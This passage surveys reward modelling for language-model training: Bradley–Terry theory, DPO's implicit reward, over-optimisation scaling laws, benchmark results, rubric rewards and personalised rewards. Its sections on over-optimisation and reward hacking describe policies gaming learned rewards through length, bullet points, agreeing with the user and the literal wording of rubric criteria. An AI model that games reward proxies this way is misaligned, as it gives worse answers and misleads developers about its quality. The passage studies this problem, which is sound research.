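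They prove that a neural network on top of a fixed embedding (a vector that represents the text) learns the true reward up to a constant, if the reward is smooth enough and the comparisons aren't too one-sided. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, but the embedding is still fixed. With smoothness β = 2, tail parameter α = 1 and an embedding of 768 numbers, halving the main factor in the bound takes about 10⁵⁸ times as many comparisons, whereas Zhu and colleagues' bound on squared error for a linear reward halves with twice as many. Real networks learn from far fewer comparisons, so the rewards people have must be simpler than the theorem assumes, in some way its conditions don't capture.

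Sun and colleagues also ask how much of the Bradley–Terry model is necessary. The model assumes that every answer has a fixed true score and that differences between annotators' personal biases follow a logistic distribution. With a normal distribution instead, a reward difference of 1 would mean a preference probability of 84% rather than 73%, but the same answer would still rank higher. A reward model that only has to pick the best of several candidates needs only to rank them correctly.

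The paper therefore tests a cruder method, which labels each answer "won" or "lost", ignores which answer it was compared with, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The classifier's score before conversion to a probability serves as the reward. More than 12,000 runs with six language models used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models and were less affected by wrong labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

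Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, especially when the two answers to one prompt were similar in quality. But the annotators in all of these runs were other reward models, which can score any answer to any prompt. It isn't clear that people could compare answers to different prompts, such as a recipe and a proof.

The order of the answers isn't enough for RLHF either. With a KL penalty, doubling every reward doesn't change the order but moves the trained policy further from the original model. The size of the reward differences therefore matters, and so does the assumed model of how people choose between answers, because it determines that size.

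### The reward inside a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))

The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

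where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Putting this back into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves the implicit reward, β log(π ÷ π_ref). DPO puts it into the usual comparison loss and adjusts π directly.

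In an example with β = 1, the original model gives answers A and B probabilities of 20% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 30% and 5%. Their implicit rewards are then log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 1.10, so the model predicts that people prefer A 75% of the time. If people prefer A more often than that, training raises A's probability relative to B's.

DPO removes the reinforcement learning loop and the reward model's last linear layer, and it doesn't need anyone to supply features. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model, the single number for each answer and the same KL penalty in the objective. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can represent any reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

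That proof assumes the policy can be anything, but an actual network has a limited number of parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network's policies can express, where "closest" depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. The resulting policy can reverse some preferences and earn less reward than the original model. Similarly, in the example of the driver on the wet road, the sign of the fitted weight depended on the share of wet days. The paper proposes AuxDPO, which adds variables to the reward during training so that it can fit what the policy alone can't.

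### Adding up over tokens again

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum:

β log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) = Σ β log(π(token | text so far) ÷ π_ref(token | text so far))

DPO therefore reintroduces the assumption that reward adds up over time. Here the assumption doesn't limit which rewards can be represented, because the state is the entire text so far.

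It's tempting to read each term as the reward for one token. The equations in *2D-DPO* (2024) give, for the optimal policy,

β log(π* ÷ π_ref) = r + V*(next state) − V*(current state)

where r is the token's own reward and V* is the best value attainable from a state, counting the penalty. The last two terms are potential shaping with no discounting. A token can thus get a high score because it is good in itself or because it leads to a good ending, and comparisons of complete answers can't tell the two apart. *From r to Q* (2024) draws a wider conclusion, that any language model is optimal for some reward over tokens, though perhaps not a well-behaved one.

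### Why the linear layer still helps

A language model already contains an implicit reward, but this reward tends to generalise worse than one computed by a separate linear layer, particularly to data unlike the training set. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and found this gap even when both used the same data, loss and language model and differed only in how they computed the reward. They trace the gap to the implicit reward's heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens.

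This makes some sense. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words, so two paraphrases can score quite differently. A linear layer scores the hidden vector, and paraphrases probably have similar hidden vectors. As in 2000, the weighted sum seems useful because what the model learns from one case carries over to others with similar features.

### Too much of a learned reward

A policy that keeps improving its score on a learned reward eventually finds answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score "gold". They labelled pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those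 labels.

They then optimised against the small models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

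Here α and β are fitted constants. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. The gold score returns to its starting value at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by the number of samples in this way, and it moved much further from the original model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

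The learned reward must be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation finds, because ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then an answer with a learned score 2 points above average has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Choosing answers with higher learned scores would gain less than those scores suggest, but it would still raise the expected gold score.

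Bigger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and didn't over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. This result fits the theory least well, because Zhu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism.

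These experiments are a fairly easy test for a neural reward, because the labels had no errors and came from a network of the same general design as the learners. Real people are probably harder to imitate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons, which is the law someone planning a labelling budget would most want.

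DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods.

### Long answers and other shortcuts

Length is the best-known feature that reward models overrate. Longer answers are often more complete, so length predicts which answer people prefer. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding words without adding content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, and of length in particular, the most common form of reward hacking. Some of this bias comes from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that length strongly affects human votes between chatbots, and that RLHF greatly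 amplifies a slight preference for length in the training data.

The obvious correction is to make the reward independent of length, but this causes other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two such corrections, one to the data and one to the model, reduced the correlation with length but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The value of an extra paragraph depends on the question, so a correction that treats length the same way everywhere repeats the mistake of giving it a fixed weight.

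Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. If the good answers in the training data tend to be both long and full of bullet points, and a developer penalises length, the policy can still raise its score by adding bullet points. The paper lists other known biases, including agreeing with the user, sounding confident and using a particular model's style. The 2024 study of over-optimisation found that, for DPO-style methods, correcting for length didn't prevent the problem and may have made it worse. It also found that smaller models relied more on length.

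### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

*RewardBench* (2024) tested whether reward models pick the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores produced worse policies when used for training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of its six domains, the reward model has to find the one good answer among four. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The format alone could account for much of this drop, since a model that gets 90% of independent pairwise comparisons right would pick the good answer over all three others only 73% of the time. The drop therefore can't be attributed to the new prompts alone.

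The "ties" domain tests whether a reward model separates right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates right answers from each other, which accuracy doesn't measure. For example, "red" and "green" are equally right when the request is to name a colour of the rainbow. If the reward model scored "red" well above "green", RLHF would teach the policy to say "red" every time.

Reward models' benchmark scores predicted success at best-of-n well, but predicted success in RLHF less reliably. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results can be much worse when the reward model comes from a different lineage than the policy it trains. Learned features apparently work better for some policies than for others, which can't happen with a fixed list of features that means the same thing for every policy.

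### Judges that write

A language model can also judge answers in words, without a linear layer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this should help. It describes the ideal scalar reward as a weighted sum of quality dimensions, with weights that suit each case. If most of the preferred answers in the training data are detailed and polite, a Bradley–Terry model may give both qualities more weight even where they don't matter. Such a model also can't reason about an answer before scoring it.

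The first complaint is about training more than about what the model can represent, because h depends on the prompt and the network could learn when detail matters. The second has some support in RewardBench 2, which includes both kinds of reward model. Each figure is a percentage:

| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
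| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (number) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of the Skywork model in maths, where working through the problem should help most, but 18 points behind on "focus", which tests whether an answer is on topic. A small network with a linear layer has the best average. But these models are from 2025, and Gemini and Claude are general assistants not trained specifically to judge answers, so the table doesn't show how good written judgements can get.

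### Rewards from demonstrated answers

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the work. If the features are frozen, the maximum entropy method from 2008 would apply almost unchanged, with answers in place of paths. Zhu and colleagues treat this method as related to learning from comparisons and extend their bounds to it.

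It is less clear whether learning a separate reward beats fine-tuning on the answers. Fine-tuning already defines an implicit reward, β log(π_tuned ÷ π_ref), by the same algebra as DPO. A separate reward is worth learning if it still works on new prompts or for another policy, which was the original argument for IRL over copying.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model write the reward as a computer program, for tasks in simulated robotics, simple grid worlds and phone apps. An evolutionary search revises the program until it explains the expert's trajectories. They report accurate rewards and policies that are competitive with ones trained on the true reward. The program can contain conditions, such as a penalty for speed that applies only on wet roads, so the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A person can still read the program and correct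 a wrong line.

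## Named criteria with adjustable weights, from 2023

A weighted sum of named criteria is even easier to read and correct than a short program. By 2023 a language model could rate how factual or helpful an answer is, given a one-line description of each criterion, so a designer could again list the features and learn only their weights.

### Fourteen features and a logistic regression

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses 13 hand-picked features, including helpfulness, factuality and readability, plus the length of the answer. A language model reads the question and the answer and rates each of the 13 from 1 to 10. The method rescales every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, then uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit 14 weights to people's comparisons of answers.

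One of their examples is a question about what someone can create with Java. The first answer is a sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the second is the single word "Robots". With the published weights and scores, five of the features contribute as follows:

| Feature | Weight | First answer's lead | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.187 | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
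| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 2.36 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.93, so these five features alone predict that people prefer the first answer 72% of the time. Readers can see that factuality contributes most, and can object that "Robots" isn't really false. A single score from a neural network doesn't show the judgments behind it, so readers can't check them in this way.

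To compare rewards, Go and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt and used each reward to pick the best. Claude 2, a language model that had no part in the scoring, then judged whether the pick beat a random one of the 16. The win rates were:

| Reward | Conversations with an assistant | Forum replies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
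| 14 features, rated by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Single score from Flan-T5, same training data | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Single score from another model, more training data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The second and third rows use the same 3-billion-parameter model, so named features clearly helped on the conversations. On the forum replies, the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

The last row suggests that the single score's main problem was too little data. Flan-T5's helpfulness rating alone also won 70.7% of the time on the conversations. Most of the gain there came from this general language model's rating, and the other 13 features added only about three and a half points. No person judged these answers.

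Stability is the better argument for the 14 weights. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data. The two compositional models still agreed about the best of 256 answers, whereas the two single-score models increasingly disagreed. They also repeated the "gold" reward test of Gao and colleagues. As the number of candidate answers grew, the rank correlation between learned and gold scores was 0.93 on both datasets for the features rated by Flan-T5, compared with 0.67 on one and 0.06 on the other for the single score. But agreement between two models with the same 14 features doesn't show that those features are sufficient, because both models could lack the same relevant feature.

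The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. Readability has a weight of +0.184 when GPT-3.5 does the rating and −0.120 when Flan-T5 does, and helpfulness falls from 0.246 to 0.037. Most of the features rise and fall together, so the regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much. A negative weight on readability therefore doesn't mean that people dislike readable answers.

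### Attributes rated by people

NVIDIA collected ratings from people instead. For *HelpSteer* (2023), participants rated answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports how closely the other four follow helpfulness in the two datasets:

| Attribute | Correlation in the first dataset | Correlation in the second |
|---|---|---|
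| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness and helpfulness share 89% of their variation. Moving weight from one to the other would hardly change which answer scores highest, so the five named attributes give fewer than five independent controls.

Coherence has a different problem, which is that its ratings in the second dataset barely vary. They average 3.63 out of 4 because recent models nearly always write coherently. A learner therefore gets little evidence about the weight on coherence, just as maps without lava gave none about lava. The weight could still matter a great deal if training later pushed a policy towards incoherent text.

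*HelpSteer2* attributes the low correlation for verbosity to raters paying less attention to it. The correlation would also be near zero if people liked a medium amount of detail and disliked both extremes. A weighted sum can't express that preference, just as it couldn't for the passenger who liked 100 km/h best. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), which has a language model rate the same five attributes, tells the model that complexity and verbosity are descriptions rather than targets to maximise. A reward built from these ratings has to treat them the same way, for instance by penalising the distance from a suitable level of detail.

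### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety matters more in an answer about household chemicals than in one about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, call fixed weights too rigid for this reason. Their model, ArmoRM, computes new weights for each prompt:

R(x, y) = g₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + g₂(x)·r₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉(x, y)

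Here r₁ to r₁₉ are predicted ratings for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and honesty. The weights g are never negative and add up to 1. They come from a small neural network, called a gate, whose only input is a vector that represents the prompt.

For example, a cautious answer might score 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, and a thorough one 0.3 and 0.9. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2 on the chemicals prompt, the cautious answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.42. If it gives them 0.1 and 0.9 on the algebra prompt, the thorough answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.36.

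For any one prompt, the reward is a weighted sum of the ratings, and a developer can see from the weights how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. The reward isn't a single weighted sum across all prompts, because a neural network, the gate, sets the weights for each prompt. If the prompt described the weather, the gate could handle the example of the driver on the wet road by giving more weight to speed on dry roads and to caution on wet ones. But it can't make the weight on one quality of an answer depend on another quality of the same answer.

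Most of the 19 ratings rise with verbosity, and nonnegative weights can't cancel this. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings. They choose each multiple so that the adjusted rating is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The multiples are the same for every prompt, including prompts that call for a long answer.

Training was cheap. Wang and colleagues started from an existing single-score reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and fitted the 19 ratings by linear regression on an ordinary processor. They then trained the gate on comparisons, using one graphics card. These are the results on the original RewardBench, in percent:

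| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| The single-score model it started from | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| NVIDIA's attribute-rated model, 340 billion parameters | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

ArmoRM nearly matches a model more than 40 times its size, which is impressive. It is less clear that the gate explains this, because ArmoRM also learned from eight datasets of ratings and ten of comparisons, and the results include no version with fixed weights. The results do show that a model can use named objectives without losing accuracy, since the single-score model scores slightly higher only on ordinary chat.

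### A checklist for every question

A fixed list of objectives has nothing specific to say about a question on, for example, kidney stones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, guided by a reference answer. Each criterion is a yes-or-no test. The explicit version of the reward is

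r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ(x, y) ÷ Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if a language model acting as judge finds that the answer meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. An automatic check of a maths answer is the special case with one criterion.

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. The criteria remain readable, but nobody can see how the judge combines them.

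Gunjal and colleagues used both versions to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The implicit version did best overall, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, the model trained with it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on a judge's score without a checklist. Training with the explicit sums also improved on the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune.

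This comparison uses only one set of four hand-picked weights, so it doesn't show that a weighted sum with better weights would lose. In a separate test, removing the importance labels ("essential", "important" and so on) raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels evidently weren't adding much.

### A wrong dose that ties with a right one

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for clarity and 2 for politeness. A clear, polite answer with the wrong dose scores 3 + 2 = 5, so it gets the same reward as an unclear, rude answer with the correct dose.

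A real rubric from Gunjal and colleagues has the same weakness. It has seven criteria for answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. With the training weights, an answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%, while an answer that gives only the recommended dose scores 19%. Yet under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that lacks an essential item is invalid.

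*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, since easier criteria can make up for a critical one. Preferential independence fails here, because clarity is worth having only if the dose is right. There are several ways to repair the sum:

| Answer | Weighted sum | Veto | Threshold of 7 | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, clear, polite | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
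| Right dose, clear, curt | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Right dose, unclear, curt | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong dose, clear, polite | 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong dose, unclear, curt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The veto multiplies the whole score by "right dose". This gives 5·dose + 3·dose × clear + 2·dose × polite, which is again a weighted sum, with two product features of the same kind as fast × wet. The threshold gives a score of 1 to any total of at least 7 and 0 otherwise. It excludes every wrong dose, but it also stops rewarding improvements above 7. The interaction term subtracts 6 points from an answer that is both clear and wrong, because a patient is more likely to follow a wrong dose when the instructions are easy to understand.

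A designer could also raise the weight on the dose to 6. With yes-or-no criteria, if one weight is larger than all the others combined, every answer with the right dose scores higher than every answer with the wrong one. But the policy can still earn points for answers with the wrong dose. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per question, and their algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 have the wrong dose, training favours the clearest and most polite of them.

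With a veto, all 16 answers would score zero and the policy would learn nothing from that question. A veto also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects each of four compulsory criteria 5% of the time, independently, it fails 19% of perfect answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies an intermediate remedy, in which criteria are grouped and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Failing one group doesn't affect the rest of the score.

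An overall judgement can also avoid the tie, because a judge that notices a dangerous dose can give the answer 1 out of 10. However, *Rubrics as Rewards* doesn't instruct its judge to do this. It only instructs the judge to score an answer that violates multiple criteria lower than one that satisfies them all.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A developer who finds a bad weight in a rubric can change it in seconds, but a missing criterion is harder to notice. Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues suggest how much omissions matter. Policies trained with four generic criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than those trained with checklists written for each question. Training with only the essential checklist items gave a score of 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for full checklists. When a language model wrote the checklists without a reference answer, the trained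 policy scored 32.0% instead of 35.9%. Training with checklists written by people gave 34.8%, so the knowledge behind a rubric seems to matter more than who writes it.

A policy can also satisfy the wording of a criterion without meeting its intent. A yes-or-no test for "recommends about 150 units" might pass an answer that recommends three different doses, one of them 150. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the rubric score as a proxy for quality. Its version of the formula also awards points for each fault an answer avoids. If the dose rubric had a fourth criterion worth −2 for jargon, a blank answer would score 2 out of 12 for avoiding it.

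This is less serious than it sounds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a version that subtracts points for faults instead. The two versions rank answers to the same question identically, except that the subtracting version raises negative totals to zero, so those answers tie.

Named features make some gaming visible. As Go and colleagues picked from more and more candidate answers, they could plot each feature and see that detail rose faster than readability. A developer could use such a plot to notice that answers were becoming too dense, but it couldn't show harm to a quality that no feature measures.

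### One set of weights per person

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a single reward has to disappoint about half of them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for a reward that adapts to each person:

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

A neural network learns the features φ from many people's comparisons, along with a weight vector for each of those people. For a new person h, the program freezes φ and fits only that person's weights, w_h. This is logistic regression, which has a single best answer and needs little data. Unlike the features in a rubric, the learned features have no names unless somebody works out what they measure.

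Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated people who weren't in the training data. Each person liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 10 comparisons from a new person, the method predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Two general language models given the same 10 comparisons did no better than chance. The method adapted well with about 30 comparisons, and further ones helped only slightly.

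The test suits the method because each simulated person's preferences were constructed as a weighted sum. In a second test, publicly available reward models replaced people and supplied 50 comparisons each. The method matched or beat a shared reward in most cases.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same structure. With fewer than 10 answers per person, it reports a gain of 10–15% over one shared reward on a standard measure of how well a score separates preferred responses from rejected ones. A separate reward model for each person did poorly because it couldn't use other people's answers.

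*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Someone who prefers short answers therefore can't have a negative weight on "detailed" and needs a separate feature that rewards brevity. The restriction also makes each person's reward a weighted average of the shared ones, which limits how far a few odd answers can shift it.

Personalising a reward from only a few answers can still make its predictions slightly worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a benchmark of simulated preferences. In the most diverse setting, a single shared reward predicted 90.4% of choices, compared with 89.0% for the method from *LoRe* and 87.7% for the factorization method.

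Their own method, which scored 95.3%, describes each person by a probability distribution instead of a single point, and lowers the model's confidence when the features favour different answers. For example, a person might put half the weight on each of two features, one of which favours answer A by 3 points and the other answer B by 1. A's average lead is 1 point, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing A. The method lowers this to 65%, so the model changes less if the person chooses B.

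It is unclear how many comparisons real people will supply. Lee and colleagues note that participants in PRISM, a dataset of real conversations, averaged only 5.7 conversations each.

New weights also don't change a language model by themselves. The simplest way to apply them is best-of-n, which Barreto and colleagues used with up to 40 answers. Bose and colleagues describe earlier work that trains one language model per shared reward and combines those models for any set of weights without further training.

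### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox return to tasks like driving and try to turn the whole design of a linear reward into a procedure. The first step converts objectives into measurable variables, usually more than a designer wants. The second step removes some of them using a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered.

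For example, hard braking and a hot cabin might cause passenger discomfort, and hard braking might also cause brake wear. Braking costs 1 unit to measure, cabin temperature 2, wear 3, and discomfort 5 because it requires a survey. Measuring discomfort and wear directly would cost 8. Measuring braking and temperature instead would cover both discomfort and wear for 3.

To find the selection with the lowest total cost in a large graph, the program treats each variable as a pipe with a capacity equal to its cost. Water flows from the root causes to the variables the designer cares about. The lowest-cost selection is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that blocks every route, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

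This assumes that the designer knows the causal links. It also doesn't ensure that a weighted sum still works after the substitution. For example, if discomfort rises steeply only when braking is hard and the cabin is hot, a weighted sum of the two causes can't represent it without a term for their product. The selection step is also in some tension with the paper's advice to use a diverse set of measures so that a policy can't game them all at once, because the step removes this kind of redundancy.

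The third step fits the weights. Each answer rules out part of the space of weights, as in the driving experiments of 2017, but Shi and Knox compute a central point of the remaining region and construct a question that divides the region through that point. The trips are hypothetical, so a question can offer a choice between spending ten more minutes and three more dollars without requiring a real route that fits. This makes useful questions easy to construct, but some are hard to answer because few people know how much a jerk of 3 m/s³ would bother them.

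The number of questions is O(n log κ), where n is the number of variables, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the permitted error. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 35 for four variables and about 77 for eight. These figures leave out a constant factor that the formula doesn't specify.

Shi and Knox report no experiment, and the procedure has no model of human error. Suppose a person would pay 30 cents to save a minute, and the program starts with a range of 0 to 100 cents. The first question is whether she would pay 50 cents, and she accidentally answers yes. The program then discards every value below 50, so its estimate converges on 50 even if she answers every later question correctly. A person who gets 2% of questions wrong has about an even chance of making at least one mistake in 35.

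The program never asks about something it has already settled, so the remaining weights never conflict with any answer. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it also means the procedure never collects conflicting answers, which can reveal a missing variable, such as the state of the road.
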